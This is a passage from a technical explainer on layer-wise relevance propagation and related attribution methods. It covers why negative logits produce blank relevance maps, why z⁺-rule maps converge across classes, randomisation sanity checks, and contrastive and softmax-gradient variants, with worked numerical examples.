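Zennit's *Getting started* guide describes another approach. Zennit, a library for PyTorch networks, runs LRP as a modified gradient calculation by overwriting PyTorch's gradients. This calculation needs a starting value at the output. If that value is the logit, LRP-0 gives (5, −6) for class B. If it is 1, LRP-0 gives (−5, 6) and the z⁺-rule gives (1, 0). Starting from 1 therefore reverses the signs under LRP-0 but corrects them under the z⁺-rule. DetoxAI, another Python package, multiplies the outputs by a vector with 1 for the chosen class and 0 for the others, so the pass starts from the unclamped logit.

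The small stabiliser ε in the denominator can also behave differently for negative scores. The formula in Julia-XAI's documentation adds ε whether the total is positive or negative. As written, ε = 0.5 would change class B's denominator from −1 to −0.5 and double the relevances instead of reducing them, and ε = 1 would make the denominator zero. A GitHub user attributes unstable LRP maps to such denominators. The user's test values include −0.1 with ε = 0.1, which add up to zero.

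### A blank map for the winning class

In a softmax classifier, an empty map does not show that the class is absent. Suppose a network gives three classes the logits −0.5, −2 and −3. The first class has a probability of 77% and clearly wins, but clamping replaces all three logits with zero. Since softmax ignores a constant added to every logit, such a shift can bring the maps back without affecting the prediction:

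| Added constant | Logits | Probabilities | Starting relevance after clamping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−0.5, −2, −3) | 77%, 17%, 6% | (0, 0, 0) |
| 1 | (0.5, −1, −2) | 77%, 17%, 6% | (0.5, 0, 0) |
| 4 | (3.5, 2, 1) | 77%, 17%, 6% | (3.5, 2, 1) |

Only the highest-scoring class can get a nonzero map with a constant of 1, but all three classes can with a constant of 4. Clamping would also produce an all-zero map for GPT-2's logit of around −100.

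In the example network, adding an output bias of 3 to both classes raises B's logit from −1 to 2. The positive contributions to B are now 2 from h1 and 3 from the bias, so h1 receives 2/5 of the relevance of 2, or 0.8, and passes it to x1. Class B's map changes from (0, 0) to (0.8, 0). With a bias of 10 instead, it would be (1.5, 0).

The constant changes the size of these maps but not their pattern. In larger networks too, the relevance that reaches the hidden neurons keeps the same proportions whatever the constant, as long as the logit is positive. So when the clamp zeroes a map, it removes a pattern that could still have been computed. LRP-0, with the bias in its denominator, gives (5, −6) in each case.

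### Models with a single output

Many binary classifiers have one logit, followed by a sigmoid, and a negative logit means "no" at the usual threshold of 50%. With clamping, every "no" gets an all-zero map, so the method can explain only "yes" decisions.

If class B were the only output of a yes/no classifier with a sigmoid, its logit of −1 would mean a 73.1% probability of "no". Two softmax outputs, with logits of 0.5 for "no" and −0.5 for "yes", would give the same probabilities, but "no" would then have a positive logit and could get a nonzero map. With the single output, the map would be all zeros, so a user would see no reason for the same prediction.

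A patient with a negative logit can still test positive if the decision threshold is below 50%. For example, a medical screening program might refer every patient whose probability of disease is above 20%. A patient with a logit of −1 has a probability of 26.9% and would be referred with an all-zero map as the explanation.

The problem is more obvious in regression, where a network predicts a quantity instead of a class. If the quantity is the difference from the average temperature, −2 °C is a normal prediction for a cold day and doesn't mean there was nothing to detect. Researchers often rescale the target so that its average is zero, and then clamping can make the maps all zero for about half of the predictions.

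Changing the output's unit can restore a map without making it useful. If a network predicts −5 °C because one neuron contributes 3 and another contributes −8, clamping the output at zero gives an empty map. In kelvin, the same prediction is 268.15, with an output bias of 273.15. The z⁺-rule then gives 2.91 to the warming neuron, nothing to the cooling one and the rest to the bias, so the map would show only the evidence for warmth even though the prediction is cold.

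So the user has to decide which prediction should count as zero. *Carefully Choose the Baseline* supports this with work in geoscience, reporting that attributing a regression prediction to its inputs has no single solution. Synthetic data can at least provide a known answer for a given reference value, as in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience* (2021).

### Other causes of blank maps

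A map can be all zeros without any clamping if no active neuron makes a positive contribution. Suppose class D has the logit −h1 − h2, which is −4. With no positive contributions, the z⁺-rule's fractions are all 0/0, and software that treats these as zero returns an all-zero map. A class with a positive logit can also get an all-zero map. An output bias of 6 would raise class D's logit to 2, but the inputs would still receive no relevance because the bias would be the only positive contribution.

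Gradient×input and most LRP rules multiply by the input's value, so inputs of zero get zero relevance and leave blank regions in the map. Mamalakis and colleagues demonstrated this by subtracting 1 from every pixel and adjusting the first-layer biases to keep the predictions the same. This gave the frames a value of 0 and the background −1. In most of the affected maps, the bodies of the frames went blank and only their edges remained, even though the network still relied on the frames. A "flat" rule, which shares relevance equally among the inputs of a first-layer neuron, did not have this problem.

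Another example is a network that computes the sum of the cosines of its inputs. When every input is zero, each cosine is 1, so the score equals the number of inputs, but the gradient×input map is zero everywhere.

Starting relevance propagation from a softmax probability can make a map nearly blank. Class B's probability is 0.25%, so the z⁺-rule gives about (0.0025, 0). This is invisible on a colour scale shared with class A's map, but rescaling the map by its own maximum makes it visible. If the explained class's logit is more than about 104 below the highest one, the probability rounds to exactly zero in 32-bit floating point, and rescaling can't help.

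The display can also hide nonzero relevance. If the plotting code replaces negative values with zero, the unclamped z⁺ map for class B, (−1, 0), looks empty. Zennit's *Visualizing Results* guide describes a colour map that runs from white at the bottom to red at the top. One scaling option places the smallest relevance at the bottom and the largest at the top. With these settings, x1 would be white and x2 bright red, although x1 has all the relevance. The guide recommends a scale centred on zero for signed maps.

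A few extreme values can have a similar effect, because they push the other values towards the colour for zero. In the report on GitHub, heatmaps with only a few visible spots had non-zero relevance elsewhere.

Grad-CAM can also produce blank maps, but for a different reason. It takes the feature maps of a late convolutional layer, multiplies each one by its average gradient, adds them up at each location, and usually applies a ReLU to the result. The ReLU sets negative totals to zero, so the map is blank if the total is negative at every location.

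An all-zero map is related to a negative logit but not equivalent to it. In a network that averages its last feature maps and then applies one linear layer, the location totals and the bias add up to the logit. Two locations with totals of 2 and −3 and no bias give a logit of −1, but the map still shows the first location. Totals of −1 and −2 with a bias of 5 give a logit of 2 and a blank map. In the forum post *GradCam*, a Captum user asks about zero output from a digit classifier with 97% accuracy. Good accuracy doesn't rule out either cause, because accuracy depends on how the logits compare with each other.

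### Finding the cause

For a blank LRP or deep Taylor map, a few checks usually narrow down the cause:

1. Print the index of the explained class, its logit and the starting relevance. This reveals a wrong class, a leftover softmax or a negative score.
2. Print the smallest and largest relevance before any rescaling or colouring. If either differs from zero, the map isn't empty, and a signed colour scale centred on zero should show it.
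3. If all the relevances are zero, compute gradient×input for the same logit. If that is zero too, check whether the inputs are zero or the hidden neurons inactive.
4. If gradient×input is not zero and the logit is negative, add a constant to the output bias so that the logit becomes positive, and run the method again. If a map appears, clamping was almost certainly the cause. Make sure that the change comes before any ReLU on the output.
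5. If the map stays empty, or if the logit was positive from the start, add up the relevances in each layer. At the first layer where the sum falls to zero, look for missing positive contributions, a bias that takes all the relevance, or a custom layer without a working rule.

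## Why maps for different classes can look the same

A class with a positive logit usually gets a nonzero map, even from software that clamps negative logits to zero. But in a deep network, the z⁺-rule can give every class almost the same map.

Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, compared maps for different classes on the ImageNet networks AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogleNet. They used the z^B-rule in the first layer and the z⁺-rule above it. For each photograph, they made one map for each of the three highest-scoring classes and a fourth for ten classes drawn at random from the top 100, a limit chosen to keep the starting score positive. All four maps were almost identical and highlighted whatever object was in the foreground.

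The ReLUs and pooling layers, which Gu and colleagues blame for the similar maps, can't be the whole explanation. The forward pass fixes which neurons are active and which value each max-pooling layer keeps, so relevance must pass through the same neurons whichever class the user explains. This limits where relevance can go, but not how much each neuron receives or with what sign. In the example network, LRP-0 uses the same active neurons for both classes, yet it returns (−4, 9) for A and (5, −6) for B. Sixt and colleagues also reject the explanation and trace the problem to the shares.

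### Averaging the maps together

The shares that a neuron passes down under the z⁺-rule are never negative and, without biases, add up to 1. These shares form a matrix with one column for each upper neuron, and multiplying a layer's relevances by this matrix gives the relevances of the layer below. The backward pass multiplies the starting vector by one such matrix after another.

A small matrix shows what happens:

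```
M = [2 1]      M² = [5 4]      M³ = [14 13]
    [1 2]           [4 5]           [13 14]
```

The ratio of the entries in the first column falls from 2 to 1.25 to 1.08. Dividing M by 3 turns its columns into shares, so that each neuron sends two thirds of its relevance to one neuron below and one third to the other. Here is what happens to one unit of relevance that starts at either neuron:

| Layers passed | Starting at the first neuron | Starting at the second neuron |
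|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.67, 0.33) | (0.33, 0.67) |
| 2 | (0.56, 0.44) | (0.44, 0.56) |
| 3 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) |

Each layer cuts the difference between the two results to a third. After seven layers the difference is below 0.0005, so the result hardly depends on the starting point.

The product approaches a matrix of rank 1, whose columns are all multiples of one column. Such a matrix turns any starting vector into a multiple of that column, so the starting vector can change the size and sign of the result but not its pattern.

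The example is simple because it repeats one matrix, and many matrices with negative entries would also converge if repeated. A network's layers have different matrices, but non-negative shares still bring the maps together because each neuron's map is a weighted average of the maps of the neurons below it. A weighted average always lies between the maps it combines, and each added layer averages the results of the layer below.

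LRP-0 can also subtract one map from another. A neuron that weighted the two bottom maps in the table by 6 and −5 would get the map (0.70, 0.30), which is further from an even split than either of those two.

### The theorem and the cases it excludes

Sixt and colleagues prove that the product of an infinite sequence of non-negative matrices converges to a rank-1 matrix if the matrices are bounded and approach a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal. Two non-negative columns are orthogonal only if they have no non-zero position in common, which here means that two neurons send their relevance to entirely separate neurons in the layer below.

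The proof tracks the largest angle between any two columns of the product. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix replaces the columns with non-negative combinations of the old ones, which lie inside the cone the old columns span, so the largest angle can't grow. Its cosine therefore never decreases, and because it can't exceed 1, it converges. If the limit were below 1, later matrices would keep multiplying the cosine by a factor that exceeds 1 by at least a fixed margin, and it would eventually pass 1. The limit must therefore be 1, except in the excluded cases.

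The example network is too shallow to show the effect. It is also an excluded case, because the z⁺-rule sends class A's relevance through h2 to x2 and class B's through h1 to x1. The two maps therefore don't overlap, and adding more layers like these wouldn't change that.

Dense layers, in which every neuron connects to every neuron below, meet the conditions, but most real layers don't fully meet them. A 1×1 convolution combines values at a single image location, so neurons at different locations have orthogonal columns and convergence happens only within each location. Larger filters overlap, which lets convergence spread across the image, though more slowly. The last convolutional layers of ResNet-50 work on a grid of only 7×7 locations, where a few successive 3×3 filters cover most of the image.

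The theorem covers products of infinitely many matrices, but VGG-16 has only 16 weight layers, so Sixt and colleagues simulated chains of random matrices with its layer sizes. Chains of non-negative matrices converged exponentially fast, reaching a single direction to within floating-point precision after seven multiplications. Setting half the entries to zero slowed convergence only slightly. The simulation treated every convolution as 1×1, so it ignored the spatial layout.

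### Measurements on three networks

Sixt and colleagues then tested a six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, along with VGG-16 and ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using 200 validation images. Besides LRP and deep Taylor decomposition, they included several other methods that alter the backward pass:

- Excitation backpropagation uses the z⁺-rule.
- PatternNet and PatternAttribution estimate from data which part of a neuron's input carries the signal.
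- Guided backpropagation, Deconv and RectGrad discard negative or small values from the gradient on the way back.
- DeepLIFT explains the difference between the score of an input and that of a reference input.

One experiment used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images, to compare the map for the correct class with the map for a random class. The methods that converge scored very close to 1, while the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. In one example, Sixt and colleagues explained a VGG-16 prediction with α = 1, β = 0, first for "Persian cat" and then for "King Charles spaniel". After they rescaled both maps to the range 0 to 1, the L1 norm of the difference, which measures the absolute differences between pixels, was 0.000371.

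"When Explanations Lie" uses a measure called cosine similarity convergence to find where the class information disappears. The method starts with two random relevance vectors at an upper layer, propagates both backwards and computes the cosine of the angle between them at each layer. A value of 1 means that both vectors point in the same direction.

| Method | Cosine similarity convergence |
|---|---|
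| z⁺-rule (α = 1, β = 0) | Among the fastest; median above 0.999999 even on the six-layer network |
| αβ-rule, α = 2, β = 1 | Reaches at least 0.99 |
| αβ-rule, α = 5, β = 4 | Weaker on VGG-16, considerable on ResNet-50 |
| PatternAttribution | Slower than the z⁺-rule, but still exponential |
| LRP-0 and DeepLIFT | No convergence |

In convolutional layers they calculated the cosine separately at each location, so a high value shows only that the local patterns agree. The upper layers could still make one region brighter than another. The comparison between classes uses whole maps, so it also takes these differences in brightness into account.

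The αβ-rule with α = 2, β = 1 converges even though it produces negative relevance. In simulations by Sixt and colleagues, chains with some negative entries still converged if those entries had a small enough weight. Raising the parameters to α = 5, β = 4 weakened the convergence on VGG-16 but made the maps noisy.

DeepLIFT avoids this convergence because positive and negative relevance can turn into each other. For example, negative relevance becomes positive when it passes through a negative weight. When Sixt and colleagues removed this exchange, the positive and negative parts formed two separate chains and both converged, as the theory predicts. This is good evidence that the mixing of signs, rather than some other feature of DeepLIFT, prevents convergence. Methods that use the ordinary gradient, such as Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM, also avoid the problem, as do methods that only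 vary the input and observe the output.

Few people noticed the problem, partly because it is hard to tell a bad explanation from a surprising model. Sixt and colleagues add that the standard image datasets show one kind of object per picture, so a map of the foreground looks correct. They also say the problem may do little harm in some applications. For example, local features are enough to explain a diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan, because the disease affects the whole brain and there is little conflicting evidence.

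### Randomising the network

If a backward pass gives the same map whichever output it starts from, the map shouldn't depend on the weights of the last layers either, since these only affect the vector that enters the layers below. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) had already introduced a test for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, either cumulatively from the output down or in a single layer with the others left intact, and compared the maps before and after. If the maps stay the same, the method can't help anyone debug the network.

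In another test, a network was trained on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

The gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation failed, and its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network. Gradient×input gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had random weights, because multiplying by the input copies the picture into the map. But the signs changed almost immediately, and the rank correlation between the signed maps fell to about zero.

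Sixt and colleagues applied the top-down randomisation test to LRP and deep Taylor decomposition. The maps of the converging methods stayed nearly the same even after the randomisation reached the convolutional layers. Sixt and colleagues also found a bug in the earlier code for guided backpropagation that had kept its maps identical when the early layers changed.

Researchers still use the test routinely. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) presents it as a check on methods that do well on other measures. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists failing it as the typical weakness of methods with modified backward rules. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports low similarity between its maps before and after randomisation, and concludes that they show what the model really sees.

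### How the test can mislead

That conclusion goes too far, because noise also produces low similarity. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show this from the formula for SSIM:

```
SSIM = (2·μA·μB + C1) / (μA² + μB² + C1)  ·  (2·σAB + C2) / (σA² + σB² + C2)
```

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of each map within a small patch, σAB is their covariance, and C1 and C2 are constants. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is about zero and the second factor is small, so a method that returned new random pixels each time would score very well. The gradients of deep networks resemble noise, so the test favours them.

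Several of these researchers also wrote the original LRP paper, so they have a stake in the matter, but their other arguments are substantial too. Randomising the top of a network changes less than one might think:

- If the lower layers don't respond to a pixel, no upper layer can use it, so it should stay irrelevant whatever weights lie above. When Binder and colleagues randomised VGG-16 above its twelfth layer, the surface of a lake and a stretch of grass had little relevance both before and after.
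- Some networks have skip connections, which carry values around a layer unchanged. Randomising one late layer of ResNet-34 left the logits strongly correlated with the old ones, so a faithful map should hardly change.
- Large activations tend to dominate the next layer even when its weights are random. Take two equally large groups of neurons, one with activations at least ten times the other's. By their theorem, the chance that the weaker group contributes more to a neuron that the stronger group excites is about 3% at most.

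They also blurred the image regions that each method marked as most relevant, and found that guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat gradient×input and Integrated Gradients on this test. They conclude that the randomisation test can show whether a map responds to the weights at all, but can't rank the methods that pass. They concede that blurring has its own problems, because it produces images unlike those the network was trained on.

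Results also depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label, and both the gradient and guided backpropagation passed. The results of *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) are closer to the earlier findings. Every method that left the gradient unmodified, including DeepLIFT, responded to random weights.

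Little of this supports the z⁺-rule. The LRP maps that Binder and colleagues computed for VGG-16 combine the γ-rule with LRP-0 in the dense layers, so they aren't pure z⁺ maps. Comparing two classes in one trained network also involves no random weights. The two maps can reasonably be somewhat similar, since both classes depend on the same lower layers, but a cat and a spaniel should not get nearly the same map unless the network uses the same pixels in the same proportions for both.

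### A rival explanation

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) offers a different explanation that also covers guided backpropagation, which isn't a chain of non-negative matrices. A ReLU neuron is active when its weights point broadly in the same direction as its input. If a backward rule removes the negative terms, it adds up the weights of active neurons, and the total also tends to point towards the input, so the map resembles the image. Zheng, Sang and Xu prove that for a network with one large hidden layer and random weights spread evenly over all directions, the map is approximately the input itself.

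They test this against the rank-1 account by deleting weights in the upper layers of VGG-16 instead of randomising them. In the linear layers, they kept only 0.25% of the input neurons. The maps lost much of their content. They take this as evidence against Sixt and colleagues' theory, which they read as predicting no change. But deleting nearly all the weights in a layer can easily create zero or orthogonal columns, and the rank-1 theorem assumes there are none, so the experiment doesn't really distinguish between the two theories.

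Another experiment by Zheng and colleagues may even support convergence. To test the claim about large activations, they started the backward pass from either the largest 10% or the smallest 10% of the active neurons in a layer. The maps differed when the pass started from a low layer but were the same when it started from a high one. They conclude that large activations aren't the cause. For the z⁺-rule, a converging chain would also produce this result, since the starting vector stops mattering once enough layers lie below it. The two theories are compatible in any case, because convergence explains why every class gets the same pattern, and alignment explains why that pattern looks like the photograph.

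### When only the size depends on the class

Once the chain has converged, a map is a fixed pattern for the image multiplied by one number for the class. If no relevance is lost to biases, that number is the starting relevance, normally the logit. Maps for different classes therefore look alike, and a class whose starting relevance is zero gets an all-zero map.

To see both in the example network, suppose that x1 and x2 are not the real inputs but the outputs of three earlier layers, each of which shares relevance in the proportions of M. The z⁺ maps from the previous section then pass through three more steps:

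| Class | Relevance at x1 and x2 | After three more layers | Rescaled by the largest absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, logit 5 | (0, 5) | (2.41, 2.59) | (0.93, 1) |
| B, logit raised to 2 by a bias | (0.8, 0) | (0.41, 0.39) | (1, 0.93) |
| B, logit −1, not clamped | (−1, 0) | (−0.52, −0.48) | (−1, −0.93) |
| B, logit −1, clamped | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

At x1 and x2, the maps for A and B have nothing in common. Three layers further down, they differ mainly in size, and rescaling removes that difference. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* describes this as losing the last degree of freedom. If a negative logit enters the backward pass, it reverses the sign of the whole pattern. If the logit is first clamped to zero, the whole map is zero.

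Sixt and colleagues found that randomising the last layer sometimes flipped the sign of the maps from deep Taylor decomposition and from α = 1, β = 0, so they also compared each map with its inverted version. A score clamped at zero can't produce a flipped map, which suggests that their iNNvestigate-based version of deep Taylor decomposition propagated negative logits. Mamalakis and colleagues instead got a blank map for a negative logit.

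Clamping can therefore make a class-insensitive method look sensitive. A user who sees a clear map for the winning class and an empty one for a rejected class may think the method found evidence only for the winner. In a network where the chain has converged, the difference means only that one logit was above zero and the other was not. Adding a large enough constant to the rejected class's logit would produce a map nearly identical to the winner's. To show what counted for and against the rejected class, one has to change the backward pass itself, for example by using a mixture of rules or the contrastive form of LRP that Gu and colleagues proposed.

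## Ways to explain a class whose score is negative

Class B of the example network has a logit of −1, and clamping it to zero gives an all-zero map. Several changes to the backward pass avoid this, most of which alter the starting relevance or the rule at the output. Each change gives a map that explains something slightly different about class B.

### Starting from 1

The simplest change is to start the backward pass with a relevance of 1 for the explained class, instead of its logit, and 0 for every other class. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) do this in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, where they test whether tiny changes to an image can alter its relevance map. They then use the z⁺-rule to propagate relevance back through every layer except the first, where they use the z^B-rule.

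For class B, the map is (1, 0), which correctly identifies the input that supported B.

The resulting maps don't show the size or sign of the logit. Every map adds up to 1, whether the logit is 50 or −50, so class A's map of (0, 1) looks just as strong as class B's. This didn't matter for Dombrowski and colleagues, because they explained only the predicted class and rescaled all the maps to the same total anyway. When comparing several classes, it helps to print the logits next to the maps.

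The method works only with rules whose shares are never negative, because it reverses the signs under LRP-0. It also doesn't work for a class that has no positive contributions, such as class D, whose logit is −h1 − h2.

### A signed rule at the output

Using LRP-0 at the output and the z⁺-rule below it keeps the evidence on both sides:

```
output B, LRP-0:   R(h1) = 2,  R(h2) = −3

h1, z⁺-rule:       all of  2 goes to x1
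h2, z⁺-rule:       all of −3 goes to x2

R(x1) = 2          R(x2) = −3
```

The logit cancels under LRP-0, so each hidden neuron receives relevance equal to its contribution, whether the logit is positive or negative. The map sums to −1 and shows that x1 raised B's score while x2 lowered it by more.

LRP-0 in both layers gives (5, −6) instead. The mixed map is smaller because the z⁺-rule ignores how inputs suppress hidden neurons, such as how x2 lowers h1. In a deep network, this loss of detail also removes much of the gradient's noise.

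A stabiliser can also reduce that noise while keeping a signed rule in every layer. *Training with Explanations Alone* (2024) reports that training networks to put less relevance on image backgrounds worked better with LRP-ε than with LRP-0 or gradient×input.

### Mixing rules by depth

In image networks, the signed rule usually covers all the dense layers near the output. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) proposed such a mixture to combine the strengths of two rules. Mamalakis and colleagues describe it as LRP-0 in the dense layers and the αβ-rule in the convolutional layers. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* reports that with α = 1, β = 0, the mixture's maps change with the explained class, unlike those from a pure z⁺ pass.

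Similar mixtures are now common. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) tests LRP-ε in the classifier layers, or in all the dense layers, with α = 1, β = 0 everywhere else. Zennit has a preset called EpsilonGammaBox, which uses LRP-ε in dense layers, the γ-rule in convolutional layers and the z^B-rule at the pixels. *Software for Dataset-wide XAI* (2021) calls it a best-practice rule set.

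Sixt and Landgraf object that the later convolutional layers still have little effect on the map. Under the z⁺-rule, the convolutional layers produce a nearly fixed pattern for each part of the image, and the relevance from the dense layers only scales it. If the last convolutional layer has an 8×8 grid, changing the explained class can brighten, darken or reverse each of the 64 regions, but it can't change the pattern within them.

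The example network can illustrate both the benefit and the objection. Suppose again that three earlier layers, each sharing relevance in the proportions of the matrix M, lie below x1 and x2:

| Position of x1 and x2 | Relevance three layers down |
|---|---|
| Same image location | (−0.41, −0.59) |
| Two separate locations | (1.04, 0.96) at the first and (−1.44, −1.56) at the second |

When positive and negative relevance fall at the same location, they mix and the evidence for B vanishes. When they fall at separate locations, each sign survives, but the two values within a location are almost equal. A mixed map can therefore show which regions supported or opposed a class, but it is unreliable for details inside each region.

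The choice of mixture also needs checking for each network. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) found that LRP could locate the relevant regions better than every other method tested, but only with carefully chosen rules and parameters. The results depended on the architecture and how the model was formulated.

### Explaining the negated score

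To see what counted against class B, a user can explain −B. Reversing the signs of B's output weights gives −2·h1 + h2, which is −2 + 3 = 1. Only h2 contributes positively, so the z⁺-rule returns (0, 1). The map shows x2 as the evidence against B and omits x1, which supported B.

Explaining the negated logit works well for a yes/no classifier with a sigmoid, because the negated logit is the logit for "no". If class B were the only output, the map (0, 1) would explain the 73.1% probability of "no".

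The negated score has no such meaning in a softmax classifier, where the zero point of the logits is arbitrary. If adding 3 to every logit raises B's logit to 2, its negated score is −2, and clamping would make the map all zeros again.

### Explaining the difference between two classes

Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the difference between any two of them. With softmax, the difference A − B = 6 is also the logarithm of the ratio of A's probability to B's, so it measures how much more likely A is than B in the network's output.

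To explain the difference, subtract B's output weights from A's:

```
A − B = (−1 − 2)·h1 + (2 + 1)·h2
      = −3·h1 + 3·h2
      = −3 + 9 = 6
```

The z⁺-rule gives all 6 to h2, which passes it to x2. The result differs from what we get by computing a map for each class and subtracting one from the other:

| Rule | Map for A | Map for B, unclamped | Difference of the maps | Map of the difference |
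|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (−4, 9) | (5, −6) | (−9, 15) | (−9, 15) |
| z⁺-rule | (0, 5) | (−1, 0) | (1, 5) | (0, 6) |

LRP-0 gives the same result whether the weights are subtracted first or the maps last, because it equals gradient×input, and the gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients. The z⁺-rule discards negative contributions, so the order matters. Subtracting the weights first makes h1 evidence against A, so the rule drops it. Subtracting the maps last keeps h1 but with the wrong sign. B's negative logit gives x1 a relevance of −1, and the subtraction turns this into +1, although x1 is evidence for B over A.

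The same error can appear in software that adds an extra layer to compute A − B from the two logits. B's logit of −1 has a weight of −1 in this layer, so it contributes +1. The αβ-rule with α = 1, β = 0 then gives A a relevance of 5 and B a relevance of 1, and the inputs get (1, 5). Merging the extra layer with the output layer before the backward pass avoids the error.

The difference in the other direction, B − A, is −6. Subtracting the winning logit from a rejected class's logit always gives a negative number, so comparing a rejected class with the winner can't prevent clamping by itself. The user can instead explain A − B, which shows why A won, or use a signed rule at the output. For B − A, using LRP-0 at the output and the z⁺-rule below it gives (3, −9), so x1 favoured B and x2 favoured A.

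### Contrastive LRP

Gu and colleagues designed contrastive LRP for a different problem, which is that z⁺ maps for different classes look alike. It compares the map for the target class with a map for an artificial "opposite" class:

1. Run the network forwards and read the target's logit, S.
2. Propagate S from the target class to the inputs, which gives the map R.
3. Propagate the same amount from the opposite class, which gives the map R_dual.
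4. Subtract the maps and replace negative values with zero: max(0, R − R_dual).

The opposite class has two versions. One divides S equally among all the other classes. The other keeps the target's connections but reverses the signs of its output weights. In a two-class network like the example, both versions give the same maps.

Nothing in these steps requires S to be positive, but the last step goes wrong if it isn't:

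| Target | R | R_dual | R − R_dual | Final map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, logit 5 | (0, 5) | (5, 0) | (−5, 5) | (0, 5) |
| B, logit clamped to 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| B, logit −1 | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| B, starting from 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |

A negative logit reverses the sign of the difference, so the final step removes the evidence for B and keeps the evidence against it. A reader would then mistake x2 for the input that supports B. Starting both passes from 1 prevents this.

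In photographs containing zebras and elephants, ordinary LRP gave the same map for both animals, while contrastive LRP highlighted only the animal being explained. Gu and colleagues then covered a 9×9 patch around the most relevant pixel of each ImageNet validation image and measured how far the activation of the correct class fell:

| Network | Random patch | LRP | Contrastive LRP, other classes | Contrastive LRP, reversed weights |
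|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.077 | 0.162 | 0.209 | 0.203 |
| VGG-16 | 0.081 | 0.371 | 0.384 | 0.391 |

The improvement on VGG-16 is small, and guided backpropagation scored higher there, at 0.448, even though its maps hardly depend on the class. The test therefore measures how well a method finds an influential patch more than how well it tells classes apart. Gu and colleagues also acknowledge that maps for similar classes still look similar.

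### Softmax-gradient LRP

Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, object to penalising all the other classes equally. ImageNet has about 60 classes of birds, for example, so contrastive LRP can subtract evidence that one bird shares with many others. Their method gives larger penalties to classes to which the network assigns higher probabilities.

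It uses the derivatives of the target's softmax probability, p_t, as the starting relevances:

```
target class t:     p_t · (1 − p_t)
other class n:     −p_t · p_n
```

The z⁺-rule then propagates all these values together, with the z^B-rule in the first layer, and the last step replaces negative pixel relevances with zero. Suppose three classes have probabilities of 70%, 29% and 1%, and the first has a logit of 4:

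| Method | First class (target) | Second class | Third class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive LRP | 4 | −2 | −2 |
| Softmax-gradient LRP | 0.21 | −0.203 | −0.007 |

Contrastive LRP penalises the two rivals equally. Softmax-gradient LRP directs nearly all of the penalty at the second class, the only serious competitor.

The target's starting relevance is positive even if its logit is negative, because a probability lies between 0 and 1. When B is the target, the starting relevances are about 0.0025 for B and −0.0025 for A. The z⁺-rule turns them into (0.0025, −0.0025), and the last step leaves (0.0025, 0). Rescaling gives (1, 0), which correctly shows the evidence for B. Adding the same constant to every logit has no effect.

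However, the starting relevance is also tiny when the network is almost certain of a class. If the winning logit is more than about 17 above all the others, its probability can round to exactly 1 in 32-bit floating point. The target class then starts with zero relevance and only the penalties remain, so the final step gives a blank map.

Iwana and colleagues tested softmax-gradient LRP on VGG-16 with 50,000 ImageNet images. Like Gu and colleagues, they covered the patch around the most relevant pixel, but they also repeated the test for the second most probable class. Covering the patch chosen by softmax-gradient LRP lowered that class's probability the most at every patch size. Covering the patch chosen by ordinary LRP raised it, presumably because the patch lay on the main object and hid evidence for the top class.

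Explaining the second most probable class is a better test of class sensitivity than explaining the correct class. But it provides little evidence about negative logits, because the second most probable of 1,000 classes will usually have a high score. The method also did poorly when the target object filled the whole image or was only a minor part of it.

Both contrastive methods start with positive and negative relevances that cancel, so they depend on the differences between the classes' maps. After three layers with the proportions of M, a difference of (1, −1) shrinks to (0.04, −0.04). Rescaling makes the difference visible again, but also enlarges any noise of a similar size.

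### Reference values in regression

For regression, where zero is often arbitrary, Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models*, argue that the user should choose a reference value ỹ and explain the difference

g(x) = f(x) − ỹ

where f(x) is the prediction. The relevances keep the unit of the prediction, so a map can attribute a number of euros or years to each input.

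They give the example of an auction with bids of 1,100 and 900, in which the higher bid sets the price. Explaining the price relative to zero gives each bidder about half the credit. If the seller's minimum price is 1,000, it is more useful to explain the extra 100, which came from the first bidder alone.

For LRP, subtracting ỹ from the output bias is not enough. This changes the function to g, but the hidden neurons stay the same and LRP assigns the change to the bias. Suppose class B's output is a temperature relative to the average, and a user asks why the network predicted −1 °C rather than −2 °C. The difference is 1, but LRP-0 at the output and the z⁺-rule below it still give (2, −3), with the remaining 2 assigned to the bias.

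Letzgus and colleagues propose two solutions. The first is to retrain a copy of the network to predict g over a chosen range, with the output bias frozen so that the copy can't fit g just by changing that bias. Retraining can take a lot of computation, and the copy may learn to use different inputs from the original.

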